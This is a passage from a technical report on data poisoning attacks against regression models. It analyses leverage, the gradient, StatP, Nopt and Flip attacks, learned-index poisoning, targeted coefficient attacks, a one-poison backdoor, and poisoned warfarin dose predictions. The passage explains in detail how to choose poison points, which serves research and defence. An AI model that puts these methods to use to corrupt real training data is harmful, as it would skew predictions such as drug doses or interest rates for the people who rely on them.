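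A cut-off also changes only the outer objective. The lender in the example still trains the model on numbers, so the attacker can choose a poison point's response from a continuous range. The distance between that response and the clean model's prediction determines how strongly the point affects training.

### A running example with 100 clean points

The following calculation is original to this report and uses only ordinary least squares. A learner fits a straight line, with an intercept and a slope, to 100 clean records with a single feature. The feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so its values add up to 0 and their squares add up to 100.

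Let e_i be the residual of clean record i, which is the record's response minus the clean line's prediction. Least squares makes both Σ e_i and Σ x_i e_i equal to zero, because otherwise a small change in the intercept or slope would reduce the squared error.

The attacker adds p identical poison points at position x, each a distance r above the clean line. Retraining changes the intercept by a and the slope by b, and leaves each poison point a distance s above the new line, where

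s = r − (a + bx).

The new line must again have the smallest total squared error, so the derivatives with respect to a and b must be zero. The clean residuals cancel, which leaves

100a = ps and 100b = pxs.

Substituting these values of a and b into the equation for s gives s = r − phs, where

h = (1 + x²)/100.

The quantity h is the leverage of position x, a measure of how strongly a point there can pull the line. It is 0.01 at the mean of the feature and 0.05 at x = 2. Solving for s gives s = r/(1 + ph), and the shift of the line is therefore

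(a, b) = [pr/(1 + ph)] · (1, x)/100.

For five poison points at x = 2, each 4 units above the clean line, ph = 0.25 and pr/(1 + ph) = 16. The points raise the intercept by 0.16 and the slope by 0.32. The table compares this attack with some variations.

| Poison points p | Position x | Distance r | Change in intercept | Change in slope | Rise in clean training MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.128 |
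| 5 | 2 | 8 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.512 |
| 5 | 2 | −4 | −0.16 | −0.32 | 0.128 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.356 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.036 |

The shift is proportional to r, so doubling r doubles both changes and quadruples the rise in the MSE. Reversing the sign of r moves the line the other way but raises the MSE by the same amount, so the MSE doesn't indicate whether an attack causes overestimates or underestimates.

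The last column follows from the clean residuals. After poisoning, the residual of clean record i is e_i − (a + bx_i). Squaring this and averaging over the 100 clean records gives

new MSE = old MSE + average of (a + bx_i)².

The cross terms vanish because Σ e_i and Σ x_i e_i are zero. The change in the prediction for record i is a + bx_i, so the clean training MSE rises by the average squared change in the predictions, which is a² + b² in this example.

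Jagielski and colleagues prove a more general version for ordinary least squares with any number of features and any set of poison points. Maximising the MSE on the clean training data is equivalent to maximising the average squared change in the model's predictions on that data. Replacing the clean responses with the clean model's predictions doesn't change the poisoned model, so the attacker needs to know the clean features and the clean model, but not how the individual responses scatter around its predictions.

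The scatter still affects how serious the damage looks. The first attack in the table raises the MSE by 0.128 whatever the clean MSE was. That more than doubles a clean MSE of 0.1 but raises a clean MSE of 10 by only about 1%. Reporting damage as a ratio therefore tends to make models with a very good clean fit look more vulnerable. The equality is only approximate on new data because the cross terms no longer cancel exactly, but they should be small if the new data resemble the training data.

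The formula also shows that adding more poison points can shift the line only so far. As p grows, the line approaches the poison points and the shift levels off. With x = 2 and r = 4, the intercept can rise by at most 0.8 and the slope by at most 1.6, since at those values the line passes through the poison points. Moving the points further away, by increasing r, keeps increasing the shift until they reach the edge of the feasible range.

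An attacker who flips labels doesn't have this freedom. In a logistic classifier, an example affects its own score through the difference between its label, 0 or 1, and the predicted probability, and this difference can't exceed 1. In least squares, the distance s plays the same role and grows in proportion to r. Adaline, the spam filter that fits a linear score by least squares, uses the same loss as the line in this example. But its poison points can carry only one of two labels, so an attacker can't increase r at a given position by choosing a more extreme response.

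## Raising a regression model's overall error

An attacker who wants a regression model to be as wrong as possible usually takes W to be the MSE on clean data. Jagielski and colleagues built the best-known attack of this kind by adapting a 2015 attack by Xiao and colleagues, which poisons linear models that select features for a classifier.

Mei and Zhu poisoned several convex learners, including linear regression, in a 2015 paper that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues (2026) cite. The claim by Jagielski and colleagues (2018) that nobody had considered poisoning attacks on regression before is therefore too strong. Their study is more valuable for comparing the choices an attacker has to make.

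### Three changes to a classification attack

The adapted attack, which serves as the baseline, copies randomly chosen training records and replaces each response y with 1 − y (inverse flipping). It then adjusts only the copies' features. Its outer objective is the learner's loss on the clean training data, including the penalty on large weights. Xiao and colleagues had measured loss on training data so that the attacker would not need to collect a second data set.

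Jagielski and colleagues vary three parts of this attack:

- The starting response can come from boundary flipping, which moves it to 0 or 1, instead of inverse flipping.
- The attacker can optimise the response together with the features.
- The outer objective can be the MSE on separate validation data, without the penalty.

They also tried many ways of choosing the starting features, but to their surprise none did much better than picking records at random.

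Optimising the response only requires adding a row to M in the formula dθ*/dx_c = −M H⁻¹. Each existing row describes how the training gradient changes with one feature of the poison point, and the new row describes how it changes with the response. Raising the response by a small amount lowers the point's error (prediction minus response) by the same amount, so the new row is minus the point's features, followed by −1 for the model's constant. The Hessian H and the factor dW/dθ stay the same. The loop then moves the features and the response together and returns both to the feasible range after each step.

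### Why poison points move to the edges

Let g be the poisoned model's prediction at the poison point minus the clean model's, the gap described in the previous section. For ordinary least squares, the gradient with respect to the response is proportional to g, so if the point has already pulled the line upwards, the next step raises its response further. The response keeps rising until it reaches the end of the feasible range.

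The features are more complicated. If w₀ and w are the clean and poisoned weights, y_c is the poison point's response and f(x_c) is the poisoned model's prediction for it, the matrix equations of Jagielski and colleagues give a gradient proportional to

(y_c − f(x_c))(w − w₀) − g·w.

The first term moves the point in whichever direction strengthens the change it has already caused, and is largest while the line is still far from the point. The second term moves the point away from the poisoned line. This expression and the one for the response are approximate, because the derivation ignores the poison points' effect on the average features.

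Jagielski and colleagues print a shorter formula, g(w₀ − 2w). It leaves out y_c, which appears to be a slip. If the clean line is flat, this version always moves a poison point back toward the middle of the data. The attack algorithm uses the full matrices, so the slip should not affect the experiments.

The running example with 100 clean records shows what the correct gradient does. If the attacker adds ten poison points at the same x, each 2 units above the clean line, the shift formula from the previous section gives the following rise in the clean training MSE.

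| Position x | Leverage h | Rise in clean training MSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.033 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.056 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.089 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.080 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 0.033 |

Moving the poisoned points from the centre to x = 3, three standard deviations away, triples the damage. At the centre they can only raise the whole line, but further out they can also tilt it, which causes large errors at both ends.

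The damage falls again beyond x = 3. In general, p points at distance r from the clean line raise the MSE by

p²r²h / [100(1 + ph)²],

which is largest when ph = 1. At that position the line has moved halfway to the poison points. If the attacker moves them further out, a smaller tilt is enough to bring the line close to them. With a single poison point the best position is almost 10 standard deviations from the centre, so the edge of any ordinary feasible range comes first. With 25 points it is only 1.7.

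That calculation holds the distance r fixed, but a real attacker faces a limit on the response itself, which usually makes the edges more attractive. Suppose the clean line has a slope of 0.5 and passes through zero at the centre, and the attacker can choose features between −3 and 3 and responses between −2 and 2. At the centre, a poison point can be at most 2 units from the line. At x = 3 the clean model predicts 1.5, so a point with a response of −2 is 3.5 units away. Ten such points raise the MSE by 0.306, compared with 0.033 for ten points at the centre. Even with 25 points, the edge now produces the larger rise, 0.625 compared with 0.513 at x = 1.7.

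### The breakdown point of least squares

Without a limit on the response, a single poison point is enough. In the running example, one point at the centre, r units above the line, raises every prediction by r/101, so an attacker who wants to raise them all by 10 chooses r = 1,010. With a million clean records, the response must be about ten million units above the line, but the attacker still needs only one record. The share of the data that the attacker must control shrinks towards zero as the data set grows, so least squares, like the mean, has a breakdown point of zero.

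The reason is that a record's pull on the regression line grows with its distance from the line (see the previous section). *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) contrasts this with the hinge loss that SVMs use, which gives every example a weight between 0 and 1 in the training gradient.

Replacing squared error with absolute error removes this advantage, because a record's pull on the fit no longer grows with its error, but a record with an extreme feature value still has an advantage. When a line through the origin with slope θ is fitted by absolute error, each record off the line pulls θ up or down in proportion to |x|. In the running example, the clean records' combined pull is at most 100, so a single poison point beyond x = 100 outweighs them all and the line must pass through it. A loss that limits the effect of extreme responses must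 therefore still be combined with a limit on the features.

A breakdown point of zero means that, in theory, a single poison point can do unlimited damage, but only if the attacker is not restricted to a feasible range of values. If r cannot exceed 4, a single point at the centre raises the predictions by less than 0.04 and the MSE by less than 0.002. Attacks on regression therefore still use many poison points.

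### StatP, an attack without gradients

If the best poison points lie near the edges, an attacker may be able to put them there directly. Jagielski and colleagues propose a statistical attack, StatP, that does this in four steps:

1. Estimate the mean of each feature in the training data and how the features vary together.
2. Draw random points from a multivariate normal distribution (a bell curve in several dimensions) with those properties.
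3. Round every feature to 0 or 1, which places each point at a corner of the feasible range.
4. Ask the model for its prediction at each point, and choose whichever response, 0 or 1, gives the larger error.

The attacker needs to be able to query a trained model, but does not need to know the training records, the learning algorithm or its parameters. On the largest feature set in the study, StatP took about a tenth of a second, while the gradient attack took 337 seconds against ridge regression (a linear model that penalises squared weights) and 408 seconds against LASSO.

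StatP's points share the training data's mean and covariance after the second step but not after the third. A feature with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, becomes 0 in nearly every poison point. Jagielski and colleagues describe the points as similar to the training data because of the shared mean and covariance, but *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* more accurately describes the final points as a few isolated clusters at extreme values.

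### Which change does the damage?

Jagielski and colleagues tested the attacks on three data sets, with features and responses scaled to between 0 and 1.

| Data | Response | Records available | Features after preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Warfarin dose | 5,700 | 167 |
| Loan | Interest rate | 887,383 | 89 |
| House | Sale price | 1,460 | 275 |

They used 1,400 records from each dataset, divided equally among training, validation and testing. They studied four linear models: ordinary least squares, ridge regression, LASSO, and elastic net, which combines the ridge and LASSO penalties. The poisoning rate ranged from 4% to 20%, and each result is an average over five runs. The published attack results cover ridge regression and LASSO.

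The new attack's largest gain over the adapted baseline was for LASSO on the house data, where its MSE was 6.83 times as high. The table shows the test MSE for the combinations that Jagielski and colleagues report for LASSO, with the baseline in the first row.

| Starting rule | What the attack optimises | Outer objective | House, 12% | House, 20% | Loan, 12% | Loan, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
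| Inverse | Features | Training | 0.034 | 0.054 | 0.026 | 0.027 |
| Boundary | Features | Training | 0.080 | 0.172 | 0.028 | 0.033 |
| Inverse | Features and response | Training | 0.040 | 0.052 | 0.026 | 0.029 |
| Boundary | Features and response | Training | 0.080 | 0.172 | 0.029 | 0.032 |
| Inverse | Features and response | Validation | 0.369 | 0.369 | – | – |
| Boundary | Features and response | Validation | – | – | 0.030 | 0.0376 |

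Optimising the response did not by itself produce the 6.83-fold gain. On the house data at 20% poisoning, adding response optimisation to the baseline lowered the MSE slightly, from 0.054 to 0.052, while boundary flipping alone raised it to 0.172. After boundary flipping, optimising the response made no difference, probably because the responses were already at the ends of their range and the gradient kept pushing them outwards.

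The large jump, from 0.052 to 0.369, came when the attacker also switched the objective from training to validation data. No row for the house data combines the validation objective with optimising only the features, so it is unclear whether the switch would have been enough alone or only works together with optimising the response.

Jagielski and colleagues do not explain why the validation data helped so much. One possible reason is that the training set contained only about 467 houses, each described by 275 features. A model with so many features can still fit its training houses fairly well while its predictions for other houses become very poor. An attacker who measures damage on the training houses would not see this effect and so would have no reason to pursue it.

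An MSE of 0.369 is very high for responses that lie between 0 and 1. A model that predicted 0.5 for every house would have an MSE of at most 0.25. The MSE is also the same at 12%, 16% and 20% poisoning, so adding poison points beyond 12% had no effect on it.

Jagielski and colleagues attribute the 6.83-fold gain to boundary flipping in one passage, but it probably came from inverse flipping. Both of their tables list inverse flipping for that attack, and they say elsewhere that this was the only case in which inverse flipping did better.

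On the loan data, the best attack raised the baseline's MSE by only 39%, from 0.027 to 0.0376. Jagielski and colleagues observe that a linear model fits these data poorly even without poison. They suggest that an attacker can do more damage when the clean records lie close to the regression line, because the poison points can then lie further from those records.

Across the two models and three data sets, the best attack used boundary flipping in five of the six cases, optimised the response in five, and used the validation objective in three. An attacker who can try several versions therefore has reason to do so, and a developer who tests a model against only one may underestimate the risk.

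### Signs that the gradient attack is not optimal

The best gradient attacks usually beat StatP, but not always. For LASSO on the loan data, the MSE under StatP was 11% higher than under the best gradient attack, and for ridge regression on the health and loan data the two did about equally well. When Jagielski and colleagues used ridge regression to separate harmless from malicious PDF files, StatP did 40% better than both gradient attacks. StatP uses less information and does not search for the best poisoning points, so the gradient attacks must have stopped at poor local optima in these cases.

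In tests with substitute data, the attacker computed the poison points against a different sample of records, then added them to the real training set. On the health and loan data, the MSE was between 7% lower and 30% higher than when the attacker used the real training data. The gradient attack's results on the house data varied much more, with an MSE 78% higher for LASSO and 52% lower for ridge regression. Knowing less about the training data should not help an attacker, so the 78% increase again suggests that the original search missed much stronger poison points.

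In the study, poisoning raised the MSE to as much as 155.7 times that of the clean model. As the previous section explains, this ratio depends partly on how well the clean model fitted, so it is a poor guide to the size of the errors people would experience.

### What happened to the warfarin doses

Jagielski and colleagues measured the practical damage by comparing the doses that the clean and poisoned models predicted for the same patients. The attacker controlled 20% of the training data. The table gives the size of the change as a percentage of the clean model's dose.

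| Share of patients | Smallest change, ridge regression | Smallest change, LASSO |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 37% |
| 75% | 88% | 93% |
| 50% | 151% | 139% |
| 25% | 274% | 224% |
| 10% | 460% | 359% |

With LASSO, three quarters of patients therefore had their dose changed by at least 93%, and a tenth by at least 359%. The paper's introduction understates this result by describing 93% as the average change among 75% of patients. The paper also gives 359% as the maximum change, but with ridge regression the worst-affected tenth of patients had their dose changed by at least 460%.

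The percentages do not show whether doses rose or fell, but most of the largest changes must be increases, because a reduction cannot exceed 100% unless the model predicts a negative dose. If a patient's clean dose was 30 mg a week, the median in this data set, a rise of 139% would bring it to about 72 mg. The attacker's objective, the MSE, weights errors in both directions equally, but overdoses are likely because most clean doses lie in the lower part of the feasible range, which leaves more room for increases than decreases.

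Doctors would probably question many of these doses, so the figures are a better measure of the model's failure than of the likely harm to patients. A smaller attack might be more dangerous because it would be harder to notice. At a poisoning rate of 8%, half of the patients still had their dose changed by about 75% or more. The 2% attack described in the previous section, which reduced the number of acceptable doses by about a fifth for most models, would be even harder to notice.

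### An objective that counts the poison points

A later attack changes what the attacker measures. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, propose Nopt, which uses the same kind of gradient search but includes the poison points in the outer objective. If L is the learner's total loss, n the number of clean examples and N the size of the poisoned training set, Nopt maximises

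| L(clean and poison data) / L(clean data) − N/n |.

If the poison points resembled the clean data, the total loss would grow in proportion to the number of examples and the difference would be zero. Wen and colleagues want the difference to be large, which they describe as making the training set more dispersed.

In the classification experiments described earlier, an attack that counted its own poison points failed to reduce a network's accuracy. The same problem arises in regression. To show this with the running example, we assume the clean MSE is 1 and compare ten poison points at x = 0 with ten at x = 3, all 2 units above the clean line.

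| Position | Rise in clean training MSE | Squared error on the ten poison points | Nopt objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.033 | 33.1 | 0.264 |
| x = 3 | 0.100 | 10.0 | 0.100 |

Nopt's objective scores the first position higher, although the second does three times as much damage to predictions for clean records. At x = 0 the line hardly moves towards the poison points, so their errors stay large, and the objective counts those errors towards the attacker's score.

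Wen and colleagues compared Nopt with the 2018 attack on four linear models, using the three data sets from the earlier study and one on bicycle hire. At 20% poisoning, Nopt produced the higher MSE in all 16 cases. For LASSO, the MSE rose from 0.085 to 0.10 on house prices and from 0.049 to 0.15 on bicycle hire. But they attribute Nopt's advantage to its effect on the MSE "on the training data set". If that set includes the poison points, Nopt would produce a high MSE even without making other predictions worse.

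The comparison also depends on how well the older attack was reproduced. The reproduction reached an MSE of 0.085 for LASSO on house prices, compared with 0.369 in the original 2018 study. Nopt's MSE of 0.10 is also well below the original figure. The two studies may have prepared the data or set up the attack differently, but the result is only weak evidence that Nopt is stronger than the 2018 attack at its best.

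### Models that can bend

Leverage explains why an attacker places poison points at the edge of the input range when the model is a straight line. A nonlinear model, such as a neural network, can bend to fit those points without changing its predictions elsewhere.

A simple model of this kind sorts the 100 clean records into ten groups of ten by their feature and predicts the average response in each group. The attacker has ten poison points, each 2 units above the average of the group it joins. If all ten join one group, they raise its prediction by 1 and the overall MSE by 0.1. If one joins each group, every prediction rises by 0.18 and the MSE by 0.033. If the attacker places all ten beyond the last clean record, in a group of their own, the predictions for the clean records do not change.

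*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* reports this kind of failure for StatP. With 10% poison data, the error of a neural network rose only from 0.051 to 0.055. Results were similar for two other nonlinear models, kernel ridge regression and support vector regression. The paper's explanation is that StatP places its points in the corners of the feature space, where genuine records are rare. A nonlinear model can therefore fit both groups, while a linear model can only fit one better by fitting the other worse.

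The study's own attack, Flip, avoids this problem because it keeps the features of genuine records and changes their responses. The model then receives contradictory responses for similar features and cannot fit both, however flexible it is. In the grouped model, Flip places its poison points in groups that already contain clean records.

The researchers tested Flip on 26 data sets and on four linear and three nonlinear types of model. The attacker had only a separate quarter of each data set. The developer retuned each model's settings by cross-validation after every attack, which makes the results more realistic than those of studies with fixed settings. Adding 4% poison data doubled the MSE of most models.

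The exceptions were Huber regression and support vector regression, which both limit the influence of large errors. Flip is a favourable test for them because its poison points have extreme responses but ordinary features. Neither loss limits the leverage of extreme features, so an attacker who also chose such features could exploit it, at least against Huber regression, which is linear.

Flip follows a fixed rule, so it doesn't show how much damage an optimised attack could do. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues say they are the first to analyse optimal indiscriminate attacks on deep networks in regression. Their method differentiates through a shortened training run, as described earlier, and updates the poison points' features and responses together. It optimises the points in small batches, adding each finished batch to the training data before starting the next.

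Their objective can also reward poison points for being hard to detect. Without this reward, the attack maximises only the validation MSE. In their tests on linear regression, this version raised the test error most and produced poison points far from the clean data. They call the attacks optimal because of the problem the attacks solve, but the gradient search finds only local optima.

According to Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, in 2021 Weerasinghe and others extended the 2018 attack to a model between these extremes, linear regression on nonlinear functions of the features. This model can fit curves but is still linear in its parameters, so training remains convex and the attacker can compute an exact gradient.

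### A case where researchers can bound the damage

Researchers can tell how close an attack comes to the worst possible one for a narrow kind of regression, the kind used in learned indexes. A learned index is a database component that predicts where a record is stored. It sorts the records by a numerical key, such as a customer number, and fits a line that predicts each key's rank in the list. The database then searches near the predicted position, so a larger error means a longer search.

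An attacker can insert false keys but cannot choose their responses, because a key's response is its rank, which depends on how many smaller keys exist. Each insertion also raises the rank of every larger key by one, whereas a poison point in the attacks above doesn't change the clean responses. The attacker must place the false keys between the smallest and largest genuine ones, so that a simple check for outliers won't find them.

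In *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions*, Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026) prove that the best single false key always lies next to a genuine one. As the attacker moves a false key across the gap between two genuine keys, the MSE never rises and then falls, so it is highest at one end of the gap. The proof confirms an earlier conjecture and means that an attacker need only check the positions beside genuine keys.

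One example has seven keys: 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39. Fitting a line to their ranks gives an MSE of 0.13. The single false key that raises the MSE the most is 12, which brings it to 0.30. A greedy attacker keeps 12 and adds the best second key, 10, which brings the MSE to 0.56. The best pair, 37 and 38, gives 0.60, but the greedy attacker misses it because neither key is the best first choice.

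The greedy attack is still close to optimal in most cases. Sato and colleagues computed an upper limit on the damage any attack could do. In 3,000 test cases, this limit was on average 3% above the greedy result and never more than 25% above. In another 3,000 cases, for which they could find the best attack exactly, the greedy attack achieved at least 93% of the maximum MSE.

Their objective counts errors on both the false and the genuine keys, as Nopt does. Counting both is easier to justify for an index, which has to store every key it receives, but it may overstate the delay for users who search only for genuine records. The proofs also assume a single feature and responses set by the order of the keys, so they do not apply to warfarin doses or house prices.

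## Pushing a regression model toward a chosen value

An attacker can target the value of one prediction, the average prediction for a group, or a coefficient, which is the weight that a linear model gives to one feature. A borrower might want a lower interest rate for himself, a landlord higher valuations for every house in one district, and a manufacturer a study showing that its product has no effect on health.

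For a single prediction, the outer objective W is minus the squared distance from f(x_t) to the chosen value y*. For a group, W can be the average prediction over its members, with a minus sign if the attacker wants the average to fall. A larger shift in the chosen direction always scores higher on this objective, so the attacker needs either a feasible range or a target for the average. For a coefficient θ_j, W can be −(θ_j − c)², where c is the chosen value, or the attacker may only require θ_j to change sign.

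Attackers can also target a classifier's weights. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, made a logistic spam filter ignore the word "credit" by altering how often it appeared in the training emails. But multiplying all the parameters of a linear classifier by the same positive number leaves every label unchanged, so the size of one weight means little by itself, whereas a regression coefficient has a unit, such as days per year, and people often read it as a finding.

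### What a chosen number requires

An attacker who wants a classifier to classify a 7 as a 1 can label the poison images "1". In regression, the poison response usually has to lie beyond the value the attacker wants, because the fitted line passes between the clean prediction and the poison points. In the toy dose predictor, the attacker had to use a poison dose of 7 mg to get a prediction of 4.6 mg.

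The attacker also has to know how far the poison points will move the prediction, because an attack that aims for a chosen value can overshoot as well as fall short, unlike an attack on a classifier. In the running example with 100 clean records, ten poison points at x = 3, each 2 units above the clean line, raise the prediction there by exactly 1 because the leverage is 0.1. If the leverage were 0.05, the same points would raise it by only 0.67.

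A third requirement concerns everyone else's predictions, which an integrity attack on regression is supposed to preserve. To carry out such an attack, Jagielski and colleagues suggest measuring the attacker's loss only on the points of interest, but that objective does nothing to preserve the rest. An attacker who cares about the rest can instead maximise

W = −(f(x_t) − y*)² − μC,

where C is the collateral error, measured here as the average squared change in the predictions for clean records. The number μ sets how much accuracy at the target the attacker will give up to keep C small.

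### The least possible collateral error

For a linear model, a short formula gives the smallest C that any attack can achieve. The derivation and the comparisons based on the formula are this report's own.

Let x be a record's features followed by a 1 for the model's constant. If poisoning changes the parameters by δ, it changes the record's prediction by xᵀδ, the sum of the products of matching entries. Let Σ be the average of xxᵀ over the clean records, a matrix that describes how large the features are and how they vary together. The collateral error is then

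C = δᵀΣδ.

The attacker needs x_tᵀδ = Δ, where Δ is the desired change at the target. This product equals the product of Σ^(−1/2)x_t and Σ^(1/2)δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its square cannot exceed the product of their squared lengths, so

Δ² ≤ (x_tᵀΣ⁻¹x_t)(δᵀΣδ), and therefore C ≥ Δ²/(x_tᵀΣ⁻¹x_t).

The two sides are equal when δ is a multiple of Σ⁻¹x_t. *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression* (Li, Lai and Cui, 2020) gives the shift formula for one poison point and any number of features. By this formula, a poison point with features x moves the parameters in the direction Σ⁻¹x. An attacker can therefore reach the minimum against ordinary least squares by copying the target's features and changing only the response. The clean model plus the best δ can also serve as the target model that a model-targeted attack lacks for regression.

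A targeted attack is easier to hide in a model with more parameters. The average of xᵀΣ⁻¹x over the clean records is exactly d, the number of parameters, so the least collateral error for a target with average leverage is Δ²/d. The warfarin data in the 2018 study had 167 features, which gives 168 parameters if none of the features is redundant. An attacker could then raise one typical patient's predicted weekly dose by 10 mg while changing the other predictions by only about 0.8 mg (the square root of 100/168).

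The same argument covers the other aims, with a different list of numbers in place of x_t.

| What the attacker changes by Δ | Least collateral error |
|---|---|
| The prediction for one record x_t | Δ²/(x_tᵀΣ⁻¹x_t) |
| The average prediction for a group with average features x_G | Δ²/(x_GᵀΣ⁻¹x_G) |
| The average prediction for all clean records | Δ² |
| The coefficient of feature j | Δ² times the part of feature j's variance that the other features cannot predict |

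The last row matters when features are correlated. Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. If the attacker raises the first coefficient by 1 and leaves the second alone, C is 1. If the attacker also lowers the second by 0.9, C falls to 0.19 because the two changes largely cancel in the predictions. An attacker can therefore reverse a feature's apparent effect while barely changing the model's predictions.

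### How many poison points it takes

In the running example, Σ has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so x_tᵀΣ⁻¹x_t is 1 + x². Moving the prediction at x = 3 by 1 causes a collateral error of at least 0.1. At x = 0, the same move causes a collateral error of at least 1. Changing the slope would add error without moving the prediction there, so the least damaging change is to shift the whole line by 1.

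If the attacker places p points at the target, each a distance r above the clean line, the shift formula gives

p = Δ/[h(r − Δ)],

where h is the target's leverage. The table applies this to a shift of 1.

| Distance r | Points needed at x = 3 | Points needed at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 5 | 50 |
| 6 | 2 | 20 |
| 11 | 1 | 10 |

The attacker can use many moderate poison records or a few extreme ones. Both choices produce the same final line, so the collateral error is the same in every row, 0.1 for the target at x = 3 and 1 for the target at x = 0. At a distance of 2, the central target requires as many poison records as clean ones.

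When an attacker can add very few points, placing them beyond the target can shift the prediction more than placing them at the target. A single point 2 units above the line at x = 3 raises the prediction there by 0.18, while one at x = 9.7 raises the same prediction by 0.31. The second point causes about 5% more collateral error than the minimum for a shift of that size, which many attackers would accept.

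To change only the slope, the attacker can split the points between the two ends. Five points at x = 2, 4 units above the line, and five at x = −2, 4 units below it, raise the slope by 0.57 and leave the intercept unchanged. Putting all ten points at x = 2, 4 units above the line, raises the slope by 0.53 but also raises the intercept by 0.27.

### When the two aims conflict

The best placement of poison points depends on whether the attacker wants to maximise the overall error or move a central prediction. The table compares two placements of ten points, all 2 units above the clean line.

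| Position of the points | Rise in clean training MSE | Change at x = 0 | Change at x = 3 | Change at x = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 3 | 0.100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | −0.80 |
| x = 0 | 0.033 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Poison points at x = 3 do three times as much overall damage as those at x = 0, but the points at x = 0 move the central prediction almost twice as far. A developer who tests a model only against poison points at x = 3 would underestimate the risk to a typical customer.

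The two goals do not conflict for some targets. With ten points at this distance, x = 3 is the best position both for raising the MSE and for moving the prediction at x = 3. A record far from the average is therefore exposed to both kinds of attacker.

The last column shows that a targeted attack can also push other predictions in the opposite direction. The points at x = 3 raise the prediction there by 1 but lower the one at x = −3 by 0.8, because the line tilts. If the predictions were doses, an attack meant to overdose one patient would also underdose patients at the other end of the range.

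### Models that change locally

The bound applies to any linear model, whatever the training method, because the derivation assumes only that the predictions are linear. It doesn't apply to a neural network, whose predictions can change near the target without changing much elsewhere, so an attacker may be able to move one prediction while adding almost no error to the others.

Predicted ratings in a recommender system can behave similarly. Suppose a simple recommender predicts each book's rating as the average of its past ratings. A book has 20 ratings averaging 3 stars, and its author adds ten fake 5-star ratings. The prediction rises to 3.67, and no other book's prediction changes. The formula still holds because this model has one parameter per book, but all the collateral error falls on the target book's own ratings. Most real recommenders also use similarities between customers and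 between items, so fake ratings can affect other books' predictions. The rating scale limits the attack, since the predicted average cannot rise above 5.

An attacker can change even a linear model without affecting its predictions on clean data if those data leave a direction unused. For example, if a feature is zero in every clean record, its coefficient has no effect on clean predictions, so the attacker can set it freely. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* builds on this idea to prove that, with high probability, a single poison point can plant a backdoor in a linear regression model, even if the attacker knows none of the individual training records. The attacker must know the size of the training set, the penalty and the limits on the inputs and outputs, and must be able to query the poisoned model.

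To use the backdoor, the attacker adds a multiple α of the poison point's features x_p to an input x. In a linear model without a constant, this adds α·f(x_p) to the prediction, so the attacker can query f(x) and f(x_p) and calculate the α that gives the chosen value. If the clean data have zero mean and zero variance along the poison point's direction, the clean and poisoned models agree on all clean inputs. The paper reports that the attack always succeeded in tests on standard data sets, with no visible loss of accuracy. It deliberately leaves open whether a defender could detect the poison point. The attacker must also control the input at test time, as well as the training data.

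### Experiments on coefficients

Few experiments test targeted attacks on regression. Jagielski and colleagues left the effectiveness of integrity attacks to future work, and the January 2026 study by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested only error-generic attacks. The clearest results are for attacks on coefficients, which are easier because least squares gives exact answers.

Mei and Zhu used records of how many days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A line fitted to the 101 records slopes downwards by 0.1 days per year, which indicates warming. Their hypothetical attacker can change only the responses, which are the numbers of frozen days, and wants to hide the trend by making the slope zero with the smallest possible changes.

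The best attack depends on what "as little as possible" means. If the attacker minimises the sum of the squared changes, the attack alters almost every record in proportion to its distance from the middle year. With a slope of −0.1, it flattens the line by subtracting 5 days from the value for 1900, adding 5 days to the value for 2000 and leaving 1950 unchanged. If the attacker minimises the sum of the absolute changes, the attack flattens the line by altering only the record for 2000, but adds about 172 days to it.

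The small changes cause less collateral error. They add up to zero, so the average prediction stays the same and C is 8.5, the least possible for this change in slope. The single large change also lifts the whole line by 1.7 days, which brings C to 11.4. The small changes are easier to hide in each record too, but making them requires access to a century of data.

Li and colleagues study an attacker who adds one record to an existing data set. The vector of the record's features and response can be no longer than a budget η, and they derive the best record exactly under this limit. They test the attack on a linear model that predicts 536 days of returns on the Istanbul Stock Exchange from the returns of seven international indexes. With η = 0.2, one record greatly reduced the fourth coefficient, and with η = 0.1 another reduced the size of the fifth. Both did much better than the best of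 10,000 random records with the same budget.

However, these attacks also changed the sixth and seventh coefficients significantly. Li and colleagues therefore added a penalty on changes to the other coefficients, with a setting, η, that controls the weight on the target coefficient. With η = 1, the attack brought the sixth coefficient to zero and left the others unchanged. Ordinary gradient search did about as well for budgets below 0.7 but did worse above that, because it tended to end at the edge of the feasible range when the best record lay inside it.

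These results show that one record can be enough, but it may look absurd. If the returns are fractions, a budget of 1 allows a day on which all seven indexes and the Istanbul exchange move by 35%. The penalty also protects coefficients, not predictions. An attacker who wants to preserve predictions should let the other coefficients move to compensate, as the example with two correlated features shows.

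Li and colleagues also consider an attacker who can alter the existing features in a coordinated way. Once the budget reaches the smallest singular value of the feature matrix, the attacker can make a coefficient as large as they like. This threshold is small when some features are nearly redundant, so a model built on closely related indexes is easier to attack this way.

### Experiments on forecasts

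An attacker may want a forecast to give a particular number, because traders can profit if others expect the wrong price. Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, study models that predict each value of a series as a weighted sum of earlier ones. In their small example, the weights are 0.5 for the previous day and −0.6 for the day before that. If Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2, the forecast for Wednesday is 0.4. The model then uses its own forecasts as inputs and predicts −1 for Thursday and −0.74 for Friday.

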